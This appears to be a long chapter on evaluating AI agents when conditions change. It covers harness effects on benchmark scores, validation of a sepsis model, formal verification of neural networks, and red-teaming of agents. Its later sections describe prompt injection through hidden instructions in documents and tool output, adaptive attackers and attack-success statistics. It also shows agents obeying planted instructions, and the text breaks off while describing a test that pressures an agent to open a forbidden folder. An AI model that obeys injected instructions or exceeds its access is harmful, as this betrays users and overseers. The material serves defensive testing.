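Users reach a model through a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. In a test, the harness also runs the tasks. Changing the harness can alter results more than replacing the model. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and the score reflects how few actions a player needs compared with people.

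ARC Prize ran the model in two harnesses, each at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
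|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings. The harness accounts for a difference of 35.9 points at maximum effort and 45.1 points at high effort.

These results also support testing combinations of changes. On the standard harness at maximum effort, the model scored 62.7%. Lowering only the effort to "low" reduced the score by 45.2 points, and switching only the harness raised it by 35.9. If the two effects simply added up, making both changes would give 62.7 − 45.2 + 35.9 = 53.4%. The measured score was 98.0%, which is 44.6 points higher. Statisticians call this gap an interaction. Here it raised the score above the prediction, but an interaction can also be harmful, as with the agent that misreads dates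 only when it writes in Spanish. Testers also can't safely guess the results for settings between those tested, since on the standard harness the model did worse with low effort than with none.

*ReliabilityBench* (January 2026) tests agents while varying three things that often change together in real use: repetition, the wording of the request and infrastructure faults. It includes customers who reorder their conditions, add irrelevant details or correct themselves halfway through a task. It treats repetition, wording and faults as orthogonal dimensions, which is a sensible way to organise a test, but their effects on an agent may still interact. In a busy shop, it is ordinary for a customer to correct an order number just as the database times out, and testing each problem separately wouldn't cover this.

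OpenAI had already found a large harness effect with an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when the harness retained its reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. OpenAI was testing its own model, but it gave a plausible explanation. Under the official harness, the model lost its plans after every move and had to work out the game again. The effect may be much smaller in a refund chat of 20 messages, which puts less strain on memory than a long game.

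ARC Prize wants a common harness so that it can compare models from different companies fairly, while OpenAI wants the settings that customers use. OpenAI's argument is stronger for a claim about equivalence, because the shop needs to know how its agent works in its own software. But those settings make it easy to compare models wrongly. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including the outlet's own, mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness.

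A similar effect appears outside puzzle games. Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard includes CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. It reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better there with a harness based on Claude Code than with the leaderboard's earlier harness, though corrected grading explains part of the gain. If the refund developer changes how the agent stores earlier messages, she should treat this as a changed condition and run the 400 requests again, even though the model is the same.

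### Chips, compilers and rounding

Changes to the hardware usually have small effects on average. In the experiment by Kübler and colleagues, a different setup changed about twice as many outcomes as an identical rerun did, but the success rate barely changed. The refund developer's test is the same as for the database, with two runs on the old chip to measure ordinary variation and then one on the new chip.

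Numerical changes occasionally do real damage, as in a case Anthropic described in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). In August 2025 the company changed how its models select tokens on Google's TPU chips. The change exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that translates the model's calculations into instructions for the chip. A fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of speed.

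Averaging the results of one test run is a poor way to find such a fault. Suppose a supplier always sends each customer to the same group of servers, and one group in ten is faulty. A developer who tests from a single account then has a 90% chance of missing the problem. She can ask the supplier which chips and number formats it uses, spread the test over several accounts and times of day, and look for individual replies that make no sense. The container technology that AESIA suggests for matching the test and live environments fixes the software versions inside the container, but it can't control which chip the supplier uses or how many other requests share a batch.

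### A new hospital and its patients

When a system moves to a new site, many factors change together. A well-known example is a model from Epic, a medical records software company. The model warns hospital staff that a patient may develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone outside the company had published a large test of it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They mainly measured the chance that a random patient with sepsis has a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the result in Michigan was 0.63. At the hospital's alert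 threshold, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

The test showed that the model worked poorly there, but not fully why, because the patients, the record-keeping and the definition of sepsis may all have differed from Epic's. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) later found that the model's performance varied even among nine hospitals in one network. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that the model did about as well as guessing when they counted only predictions from before doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. Part of its apparent skill probably came from traces of the doctors' suspicion in the records.

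A developer can separate the effect of the mix of cases from the other causes. Suppose a second shop adopts the refund agent and the success rate is 82% there, compared with 90% at the first shop (invented figures). If two thirds of the second shop's requests concern electronics, the mix alone would lower the rate to 85%, as it would at the first shop after Christmas. The mix accounts for five of the eight percentage points. The other three come from something else, perhaps a different refund policy or customers who write longer messages. The developer can then change those factors one at a time, as she did with the date format.

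### Artificial changes, old records and live trials

Artificial changes, such as reformatted dates or inserted typing errors, are the best way to find out what causes a failure, because everything else stays the same and the right answer is known. The developer can also make a change as strong as she likes. But she tests only what she has thought of, and the results don't show how often each problem will occur in use. For example, an agent that fails on 17% of messages with heavy typing errors is a minor worry if one customer in 1,000 writes like that.

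Old records show how often each kind of request occurs. Last January's requests contain the real mixture of returned presents, missing receipts and angry messages that the agent will probably face next January. But the previous system or staff shaped these records. If a clerk wrongly refused a refund and the customer gave up, the record contains a wrong answer that nobody corrected. Conversations are particularly hard to reuse because a customer's second message responds to what the clerk wrote. If the agent asks for an order number where the clerk asked for a photograph, the recorded reply no longer fits. The developer can replay the first message of each conversation unchanged, but after that she needs people or another model to play the customer, which makes the test partly artificial again.

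A live trial removes this problem at some risk to customers. The shop can reduce the risk by letting the agent decide every incoming request in the background while staff make the decisions that count. This tests the agent on real requests in the new database, but it doesn't show how customers react to the agent's refusals. To learn that, the shop has to let the agent's decisions take effect, and it can assign customers at random to the old or the new database. Each customer then experiences only one condition, so the developer no longer has paired results. With the success rates from the earlier test, she would need about twice as many requests in each condition for the same precision.

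Rare failures take far more requests to detect. If one request in 10,000 leads to an unauthorised refund, the shop has to observe about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing one such refund. At 100,000 requests a year, that takes more than three months. An artificial test can create the same dangerous situation in an afternoon, so the developer should look for these failures in artificial tests first and use the live trial to learn how often the situation arises.

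## Mathematical guarantees over a range of inputs

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a defined set, whereas tests can reveal rare failures but can't rule them out, because some inputs always remain untried. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 brightness values, each from 0 to 255. An attacker who may raise or lower each value by one level, which nobody would notice, can make up to 3³⁰⁷² different images, a number with 1,466 digits. No tester could try them all, but software can sometimes prove within two minutes that a classifier gives all of them the same label, in which case no revised attack within those limits can change the label.

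Engineers call such techniques formal methods. The main guide to using them on neural networks is ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The developer describes the network as a mathematical function, states a requirement and runs a tool that returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. Part 1 of the series, a technical report from 2021, surveys ways to assess robustness, and part 3 covers statistical methods. None of the three gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

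### Local and global guarantees

A local guarantee covers only inputs close to a given one, as with the rotated picture of a car, while a global guarantee covers every input in the domain. A global guarantee therefore requires the developer to state which values each input can take. This is easy for an aircraft's speed but hard for a pixel, which has no meaning on its own, so local proofs are more common. AESIA considers both kinds of guarantee equally important for high-risk systems, because local checks help developers find weak spots and global ones give assurance over the whole expected range.

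Developers can also count how many test inputs have a local guarantee. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an image classifier that labelled 83.5% of 10,000 test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a tool proved that the label was correct and would stay the same if each brightness value changed by up to two levels out of 255. The tool ran out of time on another 6.6%. The 66.0% is an ordinary sample estimate of the share of new images that would have a guarantee. Resistance to larger changes came with a considerable loss of accuracy. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of eight levels, labelled only 57.2% correctly and had guarantees for 35.5%.

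### Four properties to check

The 2023 standard covers stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. A stable classifier still outputs "car" whatever value a single pixel takes. Sensitivity allows limited change. AESIA gives the example of an AI-controlled insulin pump, which has to keep the dose within the manufacturer's recommendations.

Relevance concerns which inputs influence the output most. A warning that an engine is about to fail should depend more on overheating than on the time of day. A calculation can establish the ranking, but people have to judge whether it makes sense. Two networks can rank their inputs differently and both be acceptable, so ISO/IEC recommends agreeing on a way to settle disputes between experts, such as a vote.

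One example of a reachability property is that a collision-avoidance network must never steer an aircraft from a permitted starting position into a collision. To prove this, the developer needs a model of how the environment responds to each action. Physics provides one for aircraft, but there are no equations for what a customer will write after the refund agent denies a request.

### Calculating with ranges instead of values

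Bound propagation passes a range of values through a network instead of a single value. Suppose a tiny model computes y = 2a − b and approves a request if y is positive. If a and b each lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the lowest possible y is 2 × 0.9 − 1.1 = 0.7 and the highest is 2 × 1.1 − 0.9 = 1.3. Since y is always positive, these two calculations prove that the model approves every request in this range, even though the range contains infinitely many inputs.

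With more layers, the calculated range can become wider than the true one. If a second layer computes z = y − a + 0.35, a tool that uses only the ranges of y and a calculates a minimum of 0.7 − 1.1 + 0.35 = −0.05, so it can't prove that z is positive. But this calculation uses a = 1.1, while y reaches 0.7 only when a = 0.9. Substituting the formula for y gives z = a − b + 0.35, which is never below 0.15. Better tools avoid this error by expressing each layer's bounds in terms of the original inputs.

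Most networks also contain units that the tools can't express exactly in this way. One common unit, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its graph bends at zero. If its input can be anything from −1 to 1, the tool encloses the graph between straight lines. The upper line allows an output of 0.5 when the input is zero, although the true output is zero. Later layers multiply these errors and add their own, and after many layers the calculated output range may be too wide to prove anything.

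A complete verifier always reaches an answer if it has enough time. Most divide the problem into smaller ones, a method called branch and bound. In the example, the tool can split the range of a at 1.0. Even with the crude method, z is then at least 0.05 in the lower half and 0.15 in the upper half, which completes the proof. The tool can also consider a ReLU's negative and positive inputs separately, since its graph is a straight line in each case, but 30 undecided units can create more than a billion cases.

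### How large a network the tools can handle

In the July 2026 competition, 13 tools attempted up to 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, used bound propagation with branch and bound to solve 3,164 of them (94%), each with a proof or a counterexample. The largest network entered was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million learned parameters.

The number of inputs that can vary may matter more than the number of parameters. The winner solved 20 of 21 problems on image-generating networks with 0.5 to 68 million parameters and five varying inputs. On image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and 3,072 varying inputs, it solved 160 of 200. The comparison is rough because the classifier problems had shorter time limits and their designers had removed the easiest ones.

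Verifiers can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but checking a claim that none exists requires a proof that other software can read. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. They also point out that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers. If a proof leaves only a tiny margin, rounding on a particular chip could change the result.

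### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can handle larger networks because it only needs to run them, not analyse their layers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Suppose the shop uses a classifier to decide whether a customer's photograph shows damage, with brightness values on a scale from 0 to 1 (the counts are invented).

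1. The developer makes 100 copies of the photograph and adds random noise to every value, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 0.5. The classifier's most frequent answer is "damaged".
2. She makes 10,000 fresh noisy copies, and the classifier answers "damaged" for 9,100 of them. Reusing the first 100 would bias the estimate, because she chose the class from them.
3. She computes a lower bound p on the true probability of "damaged" under this noise. With 99.9% confidence, it is about 0.90.
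4. If p is above 0.5, she converts it into a radius within which the most frequent answer can't change. Otherwise she gives no guarantee.

The radius is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. For p = 0.9 this is 1.28, so R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. When an attacker moves the photograph by a distance d, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. In the worst case, the probability of "damaged" falls to Φ(1.28 − d ÷ 0.5), which reaches one half when d is 0.64. This formula assumes that all the remaining probability belongs to one rival class. If the developer also has an upper bound q for the strongest rival, she can use R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which may give a larger radius.

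The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a photograph with 3,072 values, a radius of 0.64 allows an attacker to change one value by 0.64, or all of them by about 0.012 each, which is roughly three levels out of 255.

The guarantee holds with the confidence the developer chose, here 99.9%. If she certifies 1,000 photographs this way, on average at most one radius will be too large. Adding more copies increases the radius only slowly. If all 10,000 copies gave the same answer, the radius would be 1.60, and with 100,000 unanimous copies it would be 1.91. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the photograph harder to classify. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images.

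The guarantee applies to the most frequent answer over many noisy copies, not to the original classifier's single answer. The shop therefore has to classify many copies of every photograph it receives, which takes time and costs money.

### Statistical exploration in part 3

Formal methods often cover only small regions around known inputs. ISO/IEC's draft of part 3 adds statistical methods that estimate how likely a failure is across a much wider range. The draft describes these methods as not "sound", meaning that they can miss a failure that exists. The developer sets the highest acceptable failure probability in advance, as with the equivalence margin.

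If the failure probability is one in a million, ordinary sampling needs about three million inputs for a 95% chance of seeing a single failure. One method in the draft, multi-level splitting, approaches rare failures in stages. The tester samples some inputs, keeps the 1% closest to failing, and samples again around those. If each of three stages has a probability of 1%, the overall probability is 0.01³, or one in a million, and the tester may need only thousands of inputs. This works if there are near misses that lead toward the failure. The search could miss a wording that makes the refund agent pay when similar wordings have no effect.

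The draft recommends statistical tests of reachability only when the system has few possible outputs and the tester can try enough sequences. This seriously restricts their use on the refund agent, because the number of possible conversations grows with every message.

BSI published the British edition of the draft, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2026), for comment on 2 February. Voting closed on 28 April, according to ISO/IEC's 2026 entry under the same title in the Serbian standards catalogue, which still lists part 3 as a draft. Developers who cite the draft should check whether ISO has since published a final version.

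### What a proof is worth in practice

Numerical distance is a poor measure of meaning. Turning a photograph by a few degrees changes many of its pixel values but not what it shows. The competition's safeNLP problems are meant to address this for text. Their designers rewrote each sentence in several ways without changing its meaning, used a language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them. The verifier then had to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. But the box may leave out new rewordings and include sentences with a different meaning.

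The proof also covers only the small classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, not the language model that produces the numbers. Similarly, even a perfect proof about the refund agent's language model would not cover the order database, the courier's tracking record or the software that passes dates between them.

Formal methods are still of limited use for large language models. ISO/IEC identifies self-attention, the mechanism these models use to relate the parts of a text to each other, as the hardest part to verify. The competition's set of image classifiers built around this mechanism had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters each, because the designers had shrunk them. A language model with seven billion parameters is about 100,000 times larger. Smoothing doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can add a little normally distributed noise to a word. A developer could delete words at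 random instead, but the guarantee would then hold for up to a certain number of changed words, and changing a single word can reverse what a customer claims. In AESIA's example of a staff promotion system, the provider can't develop a suitable formal method and relies on statistical and empirical tests.

Defenders of formal methods can point to systems whose inputs are physical quantities, so a range of numbers corresponds to a range of real situations. The ACAS Xu networks use five numbers describing an aircraft's situation to advise it how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first checked these networks, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to 47. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that predict how long an aircraft component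 will last. Some properties require the prediction to stay accurate enough when sensor readings change by 5% to 40%. Seven tools solved all 62 of these problems, proving 45 properties and finding counterexamples to 17.

Some physical guarantees are global, meaning that they cover every state within stated limits. In another set of 12 problems, the task is to determine whether a controller for a system with two to six variables meets a safety condition in all of those states. Three tools solved all 12, proving that the condition holds in six and finding counterexamples in the other six. But a physical range can be too small to be useful. One set of problems for indoor robots covers camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than the vibration of a moving robot.

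These successes suggest using proofs for small, well-defined parts of a larger system. The work on safeNLP proposes using verified classifiers to filter the messages that reach a language model. For the refund agent, the developer could put a few lines of ordinary code between the model and the payment system to block any refund more than 30 days after purchase. She can prove that no customer message can bypass this rule, because the code reads only the two dates. But the proof assumes that the dates are right. If the code misreads month-first dates, late claims can still get through, so she also has to test the connection to the database.

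## Testing against attackers and other interacting agents

A few lines of code can block late refunds whatever a customer writes, but a language model makes most of the refund agent's decisions, and no proof covers those. To test those decisions against someone who wants them to go wrong, the developer has to let people attack the agent.

An average over typical messages, such as the success rate on honest requests, doesn't measure how soon an attacker could make an agent pay when it shouldn't. That rate would hardly change if one wording in 10,000 made the agent pay regardless of the facts. A customer who tried wordings at random would need about 6,900 attempts for an even chance of finding that one. If each refusal let him rule out half of the remaining wordings, he would need 14. Real refusals reveal less than that, but how soon an attacker succeeds still depends on how well he searches.

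### Measuring harm and usefulness together

The developer sets the attack budget before testing starts. Her description of the lying customer already limits each attempt to 20 messages or one hour. She must also decide how many people attack, how many attempts each gets, and whether they see the outcome of one attempt before planning the next. They should see it, because a real customer knows at once whether he got his money. She must also decide in advance when the test ends, because she could make almost any agent look safe if she were free to stop after any week without a successful attack.

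Attack results mean little without results on harmless work, because an agent that refuses every refund can't be tricked into granting a fraudulent one. *AgentSys* (2026), a paper on defending agents, uses three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks. Attacked utility is the share it completes during an attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

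It also helps to know how often the agent does what an attacker would want when there is no attack. In one test in *LongPIBench* (2026), a model reviewing papers produced the attacker's preferred result 3% of the time without any attack. If the refund agent overpays on 2% of honest requests, two overpayments in 100 attacks are not evidence that the attacks worked.

### Instructions hidden in documents

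In a prompt injection, an attacker reaches the agent indirectly by hiding an instruction in something it will read during its work, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool. The model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, so it may obey the hidden instruction as if the user had given it. At the shop, the instruction could be in a courier's letter that an honest customer forwards without noticing it.

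In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured task success and attack success together. They gave 19 models 40 computing tasks, such as repairing a program or setting up a server, on isolated test machines. Each model did the tasks once without interference, then again with one of 56 malicious instructions planted in the files, settings or program output it would encounter. This produced 26,220 attacked runs without added defences. A language model judged whether the agent had completed the task and whether the injection had influenced its actions. Fixed checks also looked for concrete traces, such as a stolen file.

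| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 92.5% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9% | 92.5% | 69.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 75.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 62.5% | 42.5% |
| Average of all models | 19.6% | 63.2% | 51.3% |

GPT-5 shows why a developer needs both numbers. It completed as many tasks under attack as it did without attack, so a user would have noticed nothing, yet it obeyed more than a quarter of the injected instructions. Its 1.8-point gain under attack is meaningless because it is smaller than one task, which is worth 2.5 points in the 40 tasks each model did without attack. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed far fewer injected instructions, but its task completion fell by 22 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest attack success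 rate, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because a spending limit cut its runs short.

The measured attack success rate also depends on the judge. On average, the fixed checks found successful attacks in 15.4% of runs and the model judge found them in 19.6%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, the fixed checks found more, at 11.4% compared with the model judge's 3.2%. When human reviewers checked a sample, the single judge tended to miss compromised runs, while a panel of three models agreed closely with the humans.

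Nguyen and colleagues also tested defences on a subset of tasks and attacks where the agents were especially vulnerable. An explicit warning in the agent's instructions cut attack success from 58.2% to 14.3%, while two separate filter models reduced it only to about 44%. The warning raised task completion by 42 points for one model but lowered it by 17 for another, so a developer who adds such a warning to the refund agent has to rerun the 400 honest requests.

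Of 456 successful attacks replayed in two commercial harnesses, only 102 succeeded again. Some of that drop may be ordinary variation, since an attack that works once can fail when repeated in the same harness. Still, an attack success rate measured in one harness is poor evidence of the rate in another.

### Letting the attackers adapt

The attacks in *INFUSE* come from a fixed set and don't change when they fail. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that defences that stopped every attack in a fixed set have failed against attackers who adapted to them. The developer therefore needs attackers who know how the defence works and change their attacks after each failure. Whenever she repairs a weakness, they should get a fresh budget to attack the repaired version, because replaying the old attacks only shows that she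 has blocked those.

An attack set's value as a test also depends on which system the attacks first worked against. Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks across models. Attacks that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in their study, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. No attack that had worked against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. If version 2.2 of the refund agent was easy to fool, the attacks that fooled it are a weak test of version 2.3.

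"Adaptive" can mean different things. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes an automated attacker that learns from its failures. For tests of computer use, in which the model operates a screen, the attacker practised directly on the test cases. For coding, it practised on earlier models and then attacked the new ones, so the results partly measure how well old attacks work on new models.

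Layers of defence need to be tested together. One of Anthropic's products inspects incoming content and blocks dangerous outgoing actions. If each layer let 10% of attacks through and their failures were independent, 1% would pass both. But an attacker who adapts can keep whatever gets past one layer and then work on the other, so the real rate may be far higher than 1%.

### What 300 failed attempts can show

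If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all 300 fail with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% for p = 1%. After 300 failures, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. The bound is roughly 3 ÷ n for n attempts, so 500 failures would lower it to 0.6%.

A clean record over 300 attempts is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it is compatible with an attack success rate of 1%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once, and over the next 300 attempts the chance is about 95%.

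The bound also applies only to the kind of attack tested. For example, testing a system with three hundred false claims about lost parcels provides no evidence of how it would respond to an instruction hidden in a courier's letter.

Attack tests usually violate the independence condition because testers repeat themselves. If 500 attempts are rewordings of 20 stories, the developer may have little more than 20 observations. The bound for 20 observations is 14%, compared with 0.6% for 500. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that a large set of successful attacks may also be one attack repeated many times, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

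An adaptive attacker breaks independence in another way, because he chooses each attempt based on the last. His early failures can make the agent look safer than it is if he is getting closer to an attack that works. If he is stuck on a bad idea, the hundredth failure adds almost no evidence to the first. Once a story succeeds, he'll use it again.

One solution is to count attackers instead of attempts. If ten testers each work alone, use a full budget and fail, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 26% of comparable attackers would succeed with that budget. The figure is 63% with three testers, 9.5% with 30 and 4.9% with 60.

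Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which about 2,000 people sent an AI assistant some 6,000 emails to try to make it reveal a secret. Nobody succeeded. The formula gives an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate per attempt, which is encouraging. But Willison rightly adds that these failures do not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. The bound does not cover such an attacker, who is not a random draw from the 2,000 participants.

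### Success as a curve against effort

A single attack success rate doesn't show how hard the attacker tried, so the developer should report success rates at several points in the attacker's budget. Published results for prompt injection show how much the attacker's effort matters. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Claude Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the others from Anthropic. The last column gives the expected rate if each attempt succeeded independently at the single-attempt rate.

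| Model | One attempt | With more attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

Every measured value is lower than the prediction, mainly because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and never in others. In Anthropic's computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts on Claude Opus 5 succeeded (0.54%), all in a single scenario out of 14. If every scenario had that average success rate, we would expect attacks to succeed in about nine of them after 200 attempts each.

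A developer should therefore publish both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The two can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a safeguard to Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Chance may explain the rise, but anyone who saw only the share of successful attempts would have reported a small improvement.

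The curve depends on the setting as well as the model. VentureBeat reports that the same Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. Comparisons between companies need even more care, because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have included some. Anthropic also notes that one rival's score isn't comparable because the attacks had been developed partly on that model.

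Current tests allow attackers anywhere from one attempt to a few hundred. Anthropic allowed 15 on the shared benchmark, 200 per scenario for coding and computer use, and 10 per scenario for web browsing, where professional testers wrote the attacks. With its strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browsing scenarios. Treating each scenario as one observation gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the share of similar scenarios that would fail within ten attempts. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent would give a bound of 0.23%, which is ten times too low.

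Many developers don't report an attack budget. VentureBeat compared what four of them had published by spring 2026 and found that only Anthropic reported attack success rates for more than one number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score on known attacks, and Google gave no score for prompt injection. Gray Swan now tests many companies' models for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised a model within 15 attacks in 2.3% to 94.3% of cases, depending on the model. Gray Swan says that it funds these public tests independently, but it also supplies attack tools to developers, including the tool Anthropic used.

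### What a crowd of attackers adds

Public competitions bring in people a developer might not think to hire. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls them a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are against attackers. Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. They had to get an agent to do something harmful without its final reply revealing that anything was wrong. They succeeded 8,648 times and against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

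Successful attacks kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, so the attackers didn't run out of ideas. For several models the rate rose for a while, probably because someone found an effective method and they or others reused it. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 of its successful entries came from a single participant, without whom the models would have looked safer.

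The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack privately and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all tries but 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues used all tries, which is better for measuring effort, but a reader can't compare two rates without knowing which denominator each tester used.

They regard their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants saw the conversation and knew exactly which action to provoke. That knowledge does support the claim, but an average over hundreds of people of mixed ability doesn't show how often the best of them could succeed. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, even though their average success rate against it was 0.5%. Participants also couldn't escalate over several messages, as the shop's lying customer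 does.

### How weak players beat champion Go programs

A system that excels at a task can still lose to an opponent that is poor at it. The best-known demonstration comes from Go, a board game in which two players surround territory with stones. KataGo, a freely available Go program, plays better than any human. It learned mostly by playing against itself, so its training included millions of games between strong players but very few against opponents that played in unusual ways.

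In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (first released in 2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacking program could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. Researchers call such a specialised strategy an adversarial policy. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacker didn't play Go well, and amateurs could beat an early version. It beat KataGo by steering the game into a rare kind of position, in which KataGo evaluated a ring of stones as safe until it was too late to save them. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

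KataGo's developers added such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others. One alternated between training an attacker and training the program to resist it, and the other used a different type of network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers won about 91% of games against the program trained on the extra positions, 81% against the one trained in alternation and 78% against the one with the new network. Most of the successful attacks used variants of the same ring.

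Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and programs that are very strong on average, so it should be one of the easier settings for making a system robust. The failure of these defences in Go is a reason to doubt that a refund agent is safe just because it withstood last month's attacks. The failure doesn't show that every agent has a comparable weakness, and the attackers had far more practice against their target than a shop's customer would get.

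### Other AI systems as a changing condition

Most AI systems that the refund agent interacts with won't be hostile, but they can change without notice. If the courier replaces the model in its software agent, the refund agent may receive longer reports, different wording or mistakes stated more confidently. The developer can test this change the same way as the new database, but she has to record which version of the courier's agent she tested with.

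*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), by Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind, offers a way to test agents with unfamiliar partners. A developer trains agents to play games that involve sharing, trading or competing. The testers then mix these agents with a separately trained population that they never met during training, and score only how well the developer's agents do. The developer's agents are the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others. The first version had more than 80 such scenarios and exposed weaknesses that training scores had not revealed.

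If the shop's developer has eight customer simulators and courier agents from different suppliers, she might use five while improving the refund agent and keep the other three partners for the final test. She should report the worst result as well as the average. Four hundred conversations with those three partners give a precise estimate of how the agent performs with them, but only a rough estimate for any other partner, because the sample includes just three.

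Recent experiments suggest that other agents' behavior can strongly influence an agent. In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Laurmaa describes a test by the security company Check Point. An agent in a simulated finance team had to write a report, but its instructions forbade it to open the folder containing the file it needed. The agent read a message board with updates from ten teammates. The researchers had scripted these updates so that they could change one thing at a time.

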